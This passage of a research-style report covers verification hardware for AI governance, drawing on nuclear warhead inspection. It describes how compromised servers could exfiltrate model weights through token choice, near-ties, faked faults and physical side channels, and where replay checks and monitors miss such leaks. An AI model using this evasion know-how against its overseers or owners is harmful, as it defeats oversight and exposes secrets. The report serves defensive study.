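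The engineers' main difficulty was diagnosing intermittent faults. Langner and colleagues report that both prototypes developed faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the barrier hid the information needed to diagnose them. They suggested showing error codes privately to the host, although this would add another path across the barrier. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* counts the measurement method among the programme's most important results. The programme ended as politics changed in Washington and Moscow, but scientists went on to demonstrate an AVNG prototype in 2009.

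Britain and Norway began designing an information barrier together in 2007, the first such project between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) describes a first field test of two prototypes in June 2009, at a mock dismantlement site in Norway. An early version could recognise only cobalt-60, a stand-in for weapons material. A later version checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeded a threshold. In 2012 the team tried it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, then improved its accuracy and tested it again in 2014.

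The team also wrote the software twice, once in Ada and once in assembly code, to learn which version would be easier to authenticate. A separate program has to translate Ada into instructions for the processor, while assembly code is much closer to those instructions. In *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the two governments call the barrier a research tool and say that several factors would make it difficult to use in a real inspection.

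Even a trustworthy device is of little use if inspectors don't know what it is measuring. In a 2010 exercise at a British nuclear weapons site, the hosts would not give the Norwegian inspectors building plans or explain how the containers were made. The inspectors could not tell whether the surroundings would let the hosts fake a measurement, and they never settled on an inspection strategy.

Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, blame the slow progress on the electronics. Most projects aimed for simplicity but usually ended up with fairly complex hardware or software.

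| System | Test | Processing hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMS/IB, built for the Trilateral Initiative | Six attributes | Five computers, with Intel 386 and 486 processors | ROM-DOS and Windows |
| NG-AMS, its successor | Attributes | A PC for the data and a simple 8-bit chip for the barrier | Windows XP and custom code |
| TRIS, from Sandia | Template | Two computers, with 586 processors | ROM-DOS and custom code |
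| UK–Norway | Plutonium ratio | A modern 8-bit chip | Custom, open source |
| IBX II, from Kütt and Glaser | Template | A 6502 processor in an Apple IIe | About 4,000 bytes of custom code |

The 6502 dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor. Kütt and Glaser give two reasons to trust it. It has so little capacity that hiding an extra function in its software would be extremely difficult, and a designer of a home-computer chip in the 1970s is unlikely to have planted a flaw to defeat an instrument that did not yet exist. Hobbyists have also photographed the chip and reconstructed its whole circuit, so either side can study every transistor.

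Their device records 262,144 gamma rays and sorts them by energy into 256 channels, which it merges into 12 bins. It then compares the count in each bin, Mᵢ, with the template's count, Tᵢ, by calculating

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

An item passes if its total is below an agreed limit. Kütt and Glaser used cobalt-60 as the "genuine" item and the same cobalt with a weak caesium source added as the fake. They measured each item 150 times, for two to three minutes each time, and the two items' scores were clearly separate.

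The argument from age works only if the chip is old. Factories still make the 6502, and a host could put a modern chip inside an old-looking package. Kütt and Glaser suggest checking components with X-ray microscopy or age tests. The prototype relies on two newly designed circuit cards, one of which contains a ready-made power module, so inspectors would have to examine those as well. Kütt and Glaser judged in 2019 that no barrier had yet satisfied both a host with a secret and an inspector who wanted high confidence in the answer.

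### One device to use, one to take apart

Designing the device together helps with both checks, because each side's experts can question every component before anyone builds the device. But they also need to know that the device used in the inspection matches the design, and taking it apart to check might damage or alter it.

Random selection gets around this. Suppose the host supplies ten devices that should be identical, and the inspector picks one at random to use and takes the other nine home to dismantle. If the host has doctored one, the inspector has a 10% chance of using it and otherwise dismantles it. If the host has doctored two or more, the inspector always dismantles at least one of them. The protection is much weaker if the inspector can dismantle only one device. The host's best strategy is then to doctor five of the ten, which gives it a 28% chance that the inspector uses a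 doctored device and dismantles an unaltered one. All of this assumes that the inspector's laboratory can recognise a doctored device.

MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warn in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that random selection is harder to apply than it sounds. Its value depends on the inspector keeping track of the devices throughout, because a host who could swap the chosen device overnight would make the choice meaningless.

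MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues point out that a detector or computer exposed to classified material may itself become classified and stay that way after the warhead has gone. The host can't let the inspector take the device home, because some trace of the measurement might remain inside. Even the manufacturer's engineers probably couldn't repair it. The inspector also has a reason not to let the host take it back alone, because the host could remove evidence of cheating or alter the device before the next visit. The two sides therefore have to keep the device under both their seals or destroy it together. The inspector's confidence then rests mainly on identical devices that never measured anything secret.

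### Never recording the secret

Glaser and colleagues proposed a way to avoid much of this trouble, which they explain with marbles. Alice has two bags that contain the same number of marbles, and she wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts them to check that she was honest. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets. If Bob counts 442 marbles in both, he knows that the bags matched, but he can't tell whether each held 30 marbles or 50.

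Their 2014 paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, applies the idea to neutrons. An array of detectors stands behind the warhead. Each detector is a tube of gel in which passing neutrons create visible bubbles. The host secretly preloads the tubes with bubbles to make a negative image of a genuine warhead. If a tube behind a dense part would normally gain 600 bubbles and the agreed total is 1,000, the host preloads it with 400. After the measurement, every tube behind a genuine warhead should contain 1,000 bubbles, apart from random variation. The inspector could have predicted that result, so learns nothing from it about the design.

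A dishonest host could make a fake warhead and preload an array with a negative to match it. To prevent this, the inspector decides at the last minute which preloaded array goes with which object, and at least one of the objects is a reference warhead that the inspector already accepts as genuine. With one reference and one fake, the host has a 50% chance of escaping detection in the first round but only about a 3% chance of escaping it through five. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) calculates that with ten objects and a test that misses a mismatch one time in ten, the host would escape detection 19% of the time in a single round.

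They also tested the method with real neutrons. Their "warhead" was a pattern of steel and aluminium cubes under a hood, with seven detectors behind it and an agreed total of about 1,200 bubbles. The genuine pattern produced a flat result, with variation that chance would equal or exceed 47% of the time. Three fakes, made by swapping the pattern left to right or by adding or removing a steel cube, stood out clearly. The fourth, with one aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was much closer to the borderline, with a 1.3% probability of its result arising by chance from a genuine object. They suggest a stricter criterion or repeated tests for differences this small. The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it supports the principle more than any particular inspection system.

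The detectors hold the secret in negative form until the neutrons arrive. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, notes that if the neutron source failed to switch on, the inspector would see the whole preload. A slight misalignment would show the edges of components, and errors too small to notice in one test could add up over many. A failed test also reveals some information, which makes it awkward to demonstrate that the system rejects fakes. The review suggests counting the tubes without recording each one's position.

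Their other main concern is the reference warhead. The method proves that objects are the same, so the inspector needs an independent reason to trust one of them. Otherwise, a host could pass by presenting identical empty containers as warheads. Still, they praise the inspector's last-minute choice, which they think could also be valuable with other kinds of instrument.

*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* describes a way to scramble warhead measurements physically, without electronics or software. I-Connect007's *How to Dismantle a Nuclear Bomb* reports a successful test of another method at MIT. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies digital zero-knowledge proofs to tracking warheads.

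### How much carries over to AI chips

A warhead inspection releases very little information. If inspectors asked the AVNG's three questions about 1,000 containers, they would receive at most 3,000 bits, whereas the signatures on 100,000 daily chip reports could hide 25.6 million bits. An inspector who sees the answer on a light in person doesn't need a signature, so the signature's subliminal channel disappears. The timing of the answer can still leak information. Kütt and Glaser's prototype stops after a fixed number of gamma rays, so an inspector could work out how strongly the object radiates by timing the measurement, unless the device held its answer until a set time.

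An AI agreement could copy this arrangement if it needed only occasional answers. For example, an inspector might visit a data centre every three months and read a single light for the whole cluster. The arrangement wouldn't suit a rule that requires a quick response.

The difference in speed is harder to overcome. Kütt and Glaser expect a detector to register about 2,000 gamma rays per second in a typical inspection. An H100's network link carries about 128 gigabytes per second, while a 6502 running at one megahertz can read at most about one megabyte per second. The 6502 would need about 35 hours just to read one second of the link's traffic.

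But the simple chip can serve only as the barrier, as in the NG-AMS, where an ordinary PC processed the measurements. Similarly, a data centre could let a complicated monitor examine the traffic while a tiny, well-understood circuit passed on one yes or no at a fixed time. If the monitor could send information out only through that circuit, a malicious monitor could leak at most one bit per report. The owner would then have to certify only the small circuit and the monitor's isolation. The verifier would gain much less, since it would still have to trust the complicated monitor to give the right answer.

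Power use is a more promising target for simple electronics. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier still worked well with about 39,000 readings per second from a chip's power cable. The 8-bit processor in the UK–Norway barrier runs at 16 million cycles per second, which leaves about 400 cycles for each reading. That may be enough for a basic version of the classifier. Baker and colleagues similarly argue for placing sensors and network taps, vetted by both sides, outside the AI chip. They think these could be optimised for security and fitted to existing chips, while monitoring built into the chips faces severe problems such as untrusted suppliers.

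AI workloads also change much faster than warheads. The AVNG's designers could put its program in permanent memory because the inspectors' questions would stay the same for years. A governance device may need new software whenever the chips, the training methods or the rules change, and each new version would need checking. Britain and Norway's barrier was still a research tool eight years after they started work, and Nvidia would release several generations of chips in that time. A governance device must also deal with owners who can rewrite a program to make forbidden work look innocent, a problem that doesn't arise with plutonium because it doesn't change in response to a detector.

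A guarantee processor would also spend years next to the weights, while inspection equipment spends minutes or hours next to a warhead. If the rule about contaminated equipment applied to AI chips, no faulty processor could go back to its manufacturer for diagnosis, and every replacement would need the same scrutiny as the original.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that rival states could build a device they both trusted. The states would design it together and justify each choice, which would make it hard to pass off a deliberate weakness as ordinary engineering. If that failed, each side could supply its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock down whenever the two outputs differed. Neither side could then slip extra data into a report without the other's help. This works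 only if the specification determines every bit of the output, including the signature and its timing. Both sides would also have to trust the part that compares the outputs and the enclosure around it. One side could still rig its processor to force a shutdown, which would stop the owner's work and might itself be a signal.

Aarne and Petrie also propose random selection. Inspectors would thoroughly test perhaps one finished device in 1,000, and customers would receive devices at random so that a saboteur couldn't direct a bad batch to a particular buyer. If a factory had compromised 1,000 devices, this would have a 63% chance of catching at least one, but if it had compromised only one, the chance would be 0.1%. In a warhead inspection, the inspector can dismantle nine devices for every one it uses, but no AI company would buy ten accelerators to run one. That ratio is affordable only if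 the device is cheap and separate from the AI chip, or if a few devices can monitor a whole building.

AI companies may be able to accept a less reliable barrier than weapons laboratories can, because a commercial model loses much of its value when a better one comes out, while a leaked warhead design stays dangerous for decades. This argument is weaker for a state that uses its chips for military or intelligence work, since some of those secrets stay sensitive for as long as a warhead design does.

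## Controlling every way out of a data centre

An owner can also assume that a governance device is malicious, rather than try to prove that it isn't, and control everything that could carry data away from it. Even if the device copies the model weights, it then has no way to send them to anyone. The same controls work against AI chips, network cards and other components from makers the owner doesn't trust, so an owner who fears backdoors might want the controls even without governance hardware.

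### Air gaps and data diodes

The strictest control is an air gap, which means the cluster has no network connection to the outside world. A state that trains models for its own use could work this way, with staff carrying data in and out on drives that guards inspect. The governance device could show its answer on a display, like the light in a warhead inspection. A company that sells its model's answers over the internet can't use an air gap, because it has to send data out.

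A data diode is less strict. A common design has a laser at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends leaving the sensor out of the sending device and the laser out of the receiving device, so that neither can work in reverse. The owner can also tap the fibre on both sides of the diode to check that no light travels backwards.

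A diode that points inwards, as Dalrymple wanted for flexHEG, lets a governance device receive a verifier's questions without letting anything out. One that points outwards lets reports leave and prevents anyone from sending the device a shutdown order or a trigger for a hidden function over that link. But it doesn't restrict what the device sends, which could include the model's weights, so an owner who needs an outward link has to check what passes along it.

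### The Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues have designed a Secure Gateway Device that would carry all traffic between a cluster and the outside world. Its main purpose is to give the verifier a record of that traffic, so that the owner can't hide the results of undeclared work. But to make the record, the verifier's equipment may have to read customers' questions and answers, so the design also has to stop that equipment from passing them on.

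An outgoing packet, such as part of an answer to a customer, would go through these steps:

1. Before the packet arrives, the owner's and verifier's random-number generators produce a shared list of values by coin flip, with each side committing to its numbers before it sees the other's.
2. An active warden, a device that intercepts traffic and rewrites or re-times whatever could carry a hidden message, cleans the packet's header. It sets the padding to zero and replaces fields that must stay unpredictable with values from the shared list.
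3. The warden holds packets for a short time and releases them on a fixed schedule.
4. A processor that the verifier trusts computes a hash of the packet's contents, usually together with those of other packets. The packet itself goes on to the customer.
5. The hash processor sends the hash, and nothing else, along a separate fibre towards the verifier. A passive optical splitter on this fibre gives the owner a copy. The owner has the same traffic, so it can calculate what the hash should be.
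6. A re-timing device that the owner controls receives each hash and sends it on at a time of its own. Another splitter returns a copy of this output to the hash processor, which checks that the owner changed nothing.

The verifier stores the hashes. It can later choose some at random and ask the owner to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where the original work can be repeated.

Each header field is a covert channel. For example, a computer that opens a connection picks a port number, often from about 28,000 possibilities, and that choice can carry nearly 15 bits. The warden can't use a fixed number every time, because predictable values in some fields would help attackers hijack connections, so the design needs random values that neither side controls.

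An optical splitter is a piece of glass that divides light between two fibres. It has no electronics, so it can't store data or run a hidden program, and both sides can inspect it. Each side then needs to trust only its own processors.

| Part | Whom it protects | Against what |
|---|---|---|
| Splitter before the re-timer | Owner | A hash processor that sends more than hashes |
| Owner's re-timer | Owner | Data hidden in the timing or light of the hash signal |
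| Splitter after the re-timer | Verifier | An owner who alters or replaces hashes |
| Active warden | Verifier, and an owner with compromised chips | Data hidden in packet headers or timing |
| Coin flip | Both | Random values that the other side chose |

A malicious hash processor can hide little in its output, because a given set of data has only one correct hash. In Cankaya's later draft, the processor also signs its hashes. Each hash would need to have only one valid signature, or the signatures would reopen the subliminal channel. The splitter by itself reveals a leak only as it happens. The owner could prevent the leak by having the re-timer hold each hash until the owner's own calculation matches it.

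Even correct hashes can reveal some of the text they cover. If each hash covered a single token of an answer, the verifier could calculate the hashes of all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and use them to read the whole answer. Longer stretches are harder to guess. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could recover up to about seven tokens of meaningful text in a month, and suggest grouping at least ten tokens together or hashing 100 packets at a time. An owner could also encrypt the cluster's internal links and keep the keys for later audits. The hash processor would then receive only encrypted text, and the guessing attack should fail.

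The owner also has to keep all the data that was hashed. For 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of outgoing text would take up to 1,260 petabytes, a deliberately pessimistic figure, and that the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, under 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Theft may be a bigger problem than the expense, because the drives would hold a year of customers' conversations.

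### What could still get past the gateway

Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much hidden data could still leave through the gateway in traffic from the cluster to outsiders, despite these measures. Their estimates don't cover the hashes sent to the verifier. They consider a dishonest owner, but a hidden function in the owner's chips or network cards could use the same routes, with an accomplice posing as a customer. The last two columns below are calculated from their rates.

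| Route | Assumptions | Estimated rate | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Time to leak a 1 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of packets sent in each 10-millisecond window | A 100-gigabit link with 200-byte packets, before further limits | 19 bits per window | 0.13 seconds | 133 years |
| Choice of words in the model's answers | 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, after replay checks | 0.1 bit per token, or 40 megabits per second | Under a hundredth of a millisecond | Under 3 days |
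| Faked hardware failures that cut off an answer | 200,000 chips, 96 failures a day, answers of up to 8,000 tokens | About 1 kilobit a day | About 5 hours | About 18 million years |

The packet-count figure is the base-2 logarithm of 625,000, the most packets that fit into one window. The order of packets from different connections could carry far more information. The warden would therefore give each connection a fixed number of packets per window and send the connections' packets in a fixed order. A malicious server could then signal only by opening and closing connections.

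The failure estimate comes from Meta's training of Llama 3, which was interrupted 419 times in 54 days on 16,384 chips. A malicious server could send a message by choosing the token at which an answer breaks off, and one choice among 8,000 carries about 13 bits. The owner could watch for unusual failure rates, or the warden could add fake failures to scramble the message.

All these figures are calculations. Nobody had built the device when Cankaya and colleagues described it, and their Python simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second. However, wardens that clean traffic at 100 gigabits per second already exist.

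### Why ordinary answers matter more than the report

The model's answers can leak thousands of times more data than either of the other routes in the table. Even after replay checks, the answers from 100,000 chips could carry as much hidden data in under two seconds as the signatures on those chips' daily governance reports could in a day.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls the server that runs a model. A language model usually has several plausible tokens at each step. The compromised server picks whichever one encodes the next piece of the secret, and the answer still reads normally. An accomplice needs only a customer account to receive the secret. The accomplice can also send commands to the server in prompts, because prompts are free text and the Secure Gateway Device does not restrict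 what they contain.

The owner can catch this by repeating the work on a trusted server. Much of the software that runs language models gives every possible next token a score, adds a random number to each score, and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can work out which token the server should have picked. The owner logs every prompt, answer and seed, then replays a random selection. Replaying an answer takes less computing time than generating it did, because the trusted server can check all the tokens at once.

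In practice, honest servers don't always match, because tiny rounding differences can change which token is chosen when two have nearly equal totals. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens could change this way. Rinberg and colleagues therefore accept small deviations and calculate the most data an attacker could hide within them. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, they cut the data that could leak to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, while wrongly flagging about one token in 10,000.

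For a site that sends out one terabyte of traffic a day, they calculate that this would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200. Cankaya and colleagues use the same 0.5% but get less than three days, because they assume 200,000 busy chips, which would send out at least 70 times as much traffic. Replay slows theft by a fixed factor, so the weights are still at risk in a very large cluster.

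The calculation also assumes that the attacker has no other way to get data out, that the logs are complete, that nobody can predict which answers the owner will replay, and that the replay server has not been compromised. The last assumption may fail if all the owner's chips come from one suspect manufacturer, since a hidden function might alter the answers in the same way on both servers.

#### Patient attackers

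An attacker who leaks slowly may never send an answer that looks suspicious by itself. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, describe a monitor that adds up weak evidence over many answers. It keeps a score that starts at 1, and after each answer multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ determines how strongly the score reacts. The monitor sets λ using only earlier answers. It averages seven such scores, each with a different threshold for what counts as suspicious, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. Honest traffic doesn't push the score up on average, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. This guarantee holds only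 while the prompts, model and equipment resemble those used to estimate q.

In tests on simulated streams of 250 answers from four models, the monitor always caught an attacker who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed was much harder to catch, because it could restrict its changes to near-ties, where honest servers also make mistakes. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor never detected an attacker who hid 0.03 bits in each token. At that rate, a 256-bit key would fit into about 8,400 tokens, or roughly 30 answers of the length tested.

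#### Exact replay

These attackers depend on rounding differences that the owner can't explain. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that most of these differences aren't random.

A chip rounds the result each time it adds two numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software, and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together. When Cankaya kept these the same, popular unmodified software gave bit-for-bit identical results, even on different chips of the same type. The exception was some software for models with compressed weights, which an owner can avoid. That software adds numbers in whatever order the parallel parts of the chip finish.

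Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the owner needs to log just one extra whole number each time the model runs. The replay server can then reproduce the original rounding, so near-ties can no longer explain a mismatch, and even a single wrong token means a fault or an attack.

Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the chips' arithmetic on an ordinary processor. It predicted every bit of the results from several types of Nvidia chip, including a full pass through a model with four billion weights. This could help the owner who distrusts all of its AI chips, because the check would no longer have to run on one of them.

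Exact replay leaves some gaps. The server must not choose its own seeds, or it could try many and keep one whose correctly computed answer happened to carry the message. A server that controls its batch sizes might be able to steer near-ties in a similar way. Sampling leaves a larger gap. If the owner replays one answer in 1,000, a server that hides a key in a single answer has a 99.9% chance of escaping notice. Judging by the speeds Rinberg and colleagues give, replaying every answer might take a tenth to a third of the computing time used to generate them. But customers expect to see an answer as the model writes it, so even a complete replay would usually find the leak after the key had got out.

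### Radio, sound, heat and power lines

A gateway cannot stop data that goes around it. Some physical leaks are accidental, such as the side channels that Kramer, Reith and colleagues review in *A Survey of Power and Electromagnetic-Based Side-Channel Attack Countermeasures*. A malicious component can use the same physical effects to transmit data deliberately.

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys these routes and proposes defences that could be added to existing data centres.

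| Route | What researchers have achieved | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 100,000 bits per second through a 15-centimetre concrete wall, using ordinary memory chips | Metal enclosures, radio noise |
| Sound | 17 million bits per second through 6 centimetres of steel, using special transmitters | Gaps between racks, vibration mounts, a break in the cooling water |
| Power lines | 1,000 bits per second by software that varies a processor's power use; far more with hidden hardware | Filters, electrical noise |
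| Heat | Inherently very slow | None proposed |

Shielding weakens the signal and masking noise drowns it out, and the two work well together. For example, to limit a one-gigahertz radio band to 1,000 bits per second, the noise has to be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. A shielded enclosure can provide much of that ratio by weakening the signal, and it also keeps the noise from disturbing equipment outside. The noise must be unpredictable, or a receiver could subtract it.

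Inspectors can check for hidden hardware by looking for parts a server doesn't need, such as ultrasonic transmitters, by X-raying components and comparing them with known good ones, or by taking a few servers apart completely. MIRI estimates that materials would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight racks worth about $32 million, not including guards and inspections. Nobody has tested the full set of defences, and the survey itself took three weeks.

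MIRI aims to limit leaks to a few thousand bits per second rather than stop them entirely. That suits its main purpose, which is to prevent an owner from secretly running large AI workloads. At 5,000 bits per second, a model with 70 billion weights would take more than three years to leak, but an encryption key would take about a twentieth of a second. An owner who fears espionage would therefore need much stricter limits.

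The argument that defenders have the advantage doesn't apply well here either, because MIRI assumes an opponent who wants to stay hidden and for whom being caught once is a defeat. The risk of being caught may well deter a treaty partner or chipmaker, which would lose the treaty or its customers, but a spy who is caught after sending a key still has the key.

The defences can also create new ways to spy. In MIRI's plan, the verifier supplies noise generators and places radio antennas inside the enclosures, pointed at the owner's racks. An antenna that can detect a forbidden signal can also pick up accidental emissions. Under Cankaya's draft, such sensors could send the verifier only an alarm. MIRI also suggests keeping some sensors' exact abilities secret to discourage cheating, which would make it harder for the owner to know what they collect. To protect itself, an owner could install its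 own shielding and filters and refuse any sensor it can't inspect.

### A complete system without shared chips

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* combines these parts into a proposal for rivals such as the United States and China. Network taps in the owner's data centre hash all traffic between groups of AI chips and the outside. The verifier picks some of the hashes and sends its choice through an inward-pointing diode to an auditing room on the same site. There, each side's own computers check the matching data, and only a verdict in an agreed format leaves. The owner compares the verdict with its own result before sending it on. Confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form.

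A malicious verifier would have three ways to get secrets out: the fibre that the owner watches, physical emissions, or the inspectors and guards. Partly because it is so difficult to prove that a chip has no hidden functions, the proposal relies instead on checks of fibres, walls and people, which the owner is better able to carry out.

The number of audits doesn't have to grow with the size of the data centre. If the verifier checks n random samples and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that less than about 3/n of the work broke the rules. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, an explanation of the proposal for general readers, 300 clean checks a day would keep cheating below 1% of the workload. It adds that the system works better for running finished models than for training them, because chips exchange far more data during training and long stretches of the work have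 no clear inputs and outputs to check.

In every audit, the verifier also learns the answer to a question it helped choose, so the owner has to understand the program that produces the verdict. A program that secretly reported whether a document mentioned submarines could pass the comparison if the owner ran the same program without reading it. Audits that end in a fault can also leak information. Cankaya counts one bit for each deliberate fault and proposes that the two sides agree on how many to tolerate.

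How much detail the system should collect is still disputed. Cankaya wants evidence that can identify every run of a model, because totals such as training compute give little information about how an owner uses its chips. This goes against the principle of collecting as little as possible. A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* argues that early systems only need to produce a warning, which rough classification of workloads could do. For an agreement that only limits the size of training runs, the commenter's approach would expose much less information.

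*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a similar system that records encrypted traffic and measures how well permitted work can explain it. The owner could repeat the work inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier could repeat it inside one that the owner controls, or the owner could supply a zero-knowledge proof. An owner who fears spying would probably prefer the proof or, failing that, an enclosure it controls. This system has no prototype yet either.

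### Unguarded chips, inspectors and slow leaks

These methods protect only chips at guarded sites. A company with eight accelerators in an office is unlikely to build a metal enclosure or hire guards, so a malicious chip there could send data over any network or radio link it could reach. Chips that leave a guarded site for repair or resale could do the same. An owner could also move forbidden work to a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya accepts this last objection and leaves the solution to politics.

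Inspectors sent to look for hidden transmitters could install them instead, because they can enter the site and handle the equipment. Cankaya suggests forming teams of people with different backgrounds who watch each other, which makes bribery or coercion harder but can't rule it out.

In the most thorough inspections, inspectors also take hardware away. MIRI thinks that dismantling parts in an outside laboratory would be a strong deterrent, although a teardown of ten racks could destroy tens of millions of dollars of equipment. The owner would want to erase all its data first, but it can't erase a hidden memory chip it doesn't know about. Inspectors may be looking for such a chip, and it may be full of the owner's data. Dismantling the hardware at the data centre, with both sides watching, would keep that data on site, but the examination would be less thorough.

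Very slow leaks through deliberately timed faults are the hardest to prevent, because a gateway cannot determine from a single fault whether it was genuine. The owner can count each part's faults, replace any part that fails more often than others of its kind, and keep the old part on site. This would not catch a device that leaks data while failing no more often than its neighbours.

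## Showing that a design has no hidden function

Controls on a data centre's exits don't help owners whose chips are outside guarded sites, and they can't fully stop a device that leaks data slowly through deliberate faults. These owners need evidence that the device has no function for leaking data. That evidence has to begin with the design, which consists of the firmware's source code and the files that describe the circuits. Engineers write the circuit files in a hardware description language, which looks much like a programming language, so a hidden function could be a few lines among many thousands.

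### Why testing is not enough

Suppose a dishonest designer adds a circuit that compares every incoming message with a secret 64-bit number and sends out the contents of memory when the two match. A laboratory testing a billion inputs per second would need about 585 years to try all 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) possibilities. A million machines, each working at that rate, could finish in about five hours, but if the designer used a 128-bit number instead, the same machines would need about 10¹⁶ years.

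Testing random inputs does little to rule out a hidden function. After a billion random inputs with no misbehaviour, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about three inputs in a billion set off a hidden function. With 64-bit inputs, up to about 55 billion inputs could still be triggers, and the designer needs only one. The trigger could also be a date, the device's thousandth report, or several ordinary messages in an unusual order.

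An engineer with the design files might find a clumsily hidden function by looking for circuits that no test has activated. A careful designer would also give those circuits ordinary work, so that normal tests activate them and the search misses them.

### Proving that secrets make no difference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced non-interference, the property that secret inputs do not affect what an outside observer can see. A proof of non-interference covers every possible input, unlike a test.

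Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, treats the device as a machine that moves from one state to another as it receives inputs, or "actions". For a governance device, some actions are secret (data from the AI chip) and others are public (requests from the verifier). In slightly simplified notation:

- run(α) is the state the device reaches after a sequence of actions α.
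- output(s, a) is the device's reply to action a when it is in state s.
- purge(α) is the same sequence with all the secret actions deleted.

The device is secure if, for every sequence α and every public action a,

output(run(α), a) = output(run(purge(α)), a)

In other words, the verifier always gets the reply it would have got if the secret data had never entered the device. A device with the 64-bit trigger would fail because, after any sequence containing the trigger, its reply depends on what is in memory.

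Nobody can check infinitely many sequences one by one, but Goguen and Meseguer's "unwinding theorem", which Rushby restates, reduces the task to checking three conditions on single steps. Two states are look-alikes if they should appear identical to the verifier.

1. Look-alike states give the same reply to the same public request.
2. If the same action happens in two look-alike states, the resulting states are also look-alikes.
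3. A secret action always leads to a look-alike of the state before it.

If all three hold, the equation holds for sequences of any length, so an engineer only has to examine each kind of action once, however long the device runs.

### When the device is supposed to reveal something

A toy guarantee processor might store one number, the total operations so far. The AI chip can send it "add n", and the verifier can ask whether the total is within 10²⁶. If the chip reports 6 × 10²⁵ operations, then 5 × 10²⁵ more, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the device correctly answers no. With these two secret actions deleted, the total would be zero and the answer would be yes, so the device fails the test because the answers differ.

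The device fails this definition because a verifier needs an answer that depends on what the chip has done. The definition therefore needs an exception for the bit the device is permitted to report. In computer science, declassification means deliberately releasing information about a secret. Rules for declassification can restrict either what is released or which route it takes.

A rule about content compares two secret histories, α and β, under the same public requests:

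if permitted(α) = permitted(β), then observed(α) = observed(β)

Here "permitted" means the agreed answers and "observed" means everything the verifier receives. Totals of 3 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵ both produce a yes, so the two reports must be identical in every byte. If the device hid part of the total in its choice of signature, the reports would differ and the proof would fail. Unique signatures make the proof much easier, because an honest device has no random choice to account for.

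A device can satisfy the rule even if the agreed answers reveal too much. If it lets the verifier choose the thresholds, for example, its answers could reveal the total after twenty questions.

Rules about which routes information can take go back to military encryption equipment. In Rushby's example, readable messages arrive on a "Red" side and leave for the network from a "Black" side. The body of each message has to go through an encryption unit, while the address goes through a bypass so that the network can read it. Red may affect Black only through those two parts. In a guarantee processor, the equivalent rule would be that secret data can affect the outgoing port only through one small circuit that compares the total with the limit.

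Rushby points out that specifying what the trusted parts must do is a separate problem. A bypass that copied whole messages into the address field would still obey the rule about routes. An owner therefore needs a proof that the comparison circuit is the only route out, which is a simple claim but has to be proved for the whole device. The owner also needs a more delicate proof, covering very little hardware, that this circuit releases only the agreed bit.

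Experts have made mistakes with these definitions. Rushby reports that Goguen and Meseguer's first method for handling such routes was incorrect, and that the unwinding theorem in a later treatment by Haigh and Young was too. Rushby had a computer check the proof of his own version. An owner should probably be wary of a declassification rule invented for one particular device.

A proof about an early plan of the device may also not hold for the finished circuits. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* warns that security properties tend to be lost as engineers turn an abstract description into a detailed one step by step. For example, if the plan allows any value in an unused field, a circuit could fill that field with pieces of an encryption key, leaking the key while still following the plan.

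### Following secrets through a circuit

Hardware information-flow tracking applies these ideas to circuit designs. An engineer labels certain bits as secret, and software works out which other bits they can affect. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If one input is secret and the other is a public 1, the output equals the secret, so the software labels it secret too. If the public input is 0, the output is always 0, so it stays public. The software applies such rules gate by gate and flags any public output that receives a secret label.

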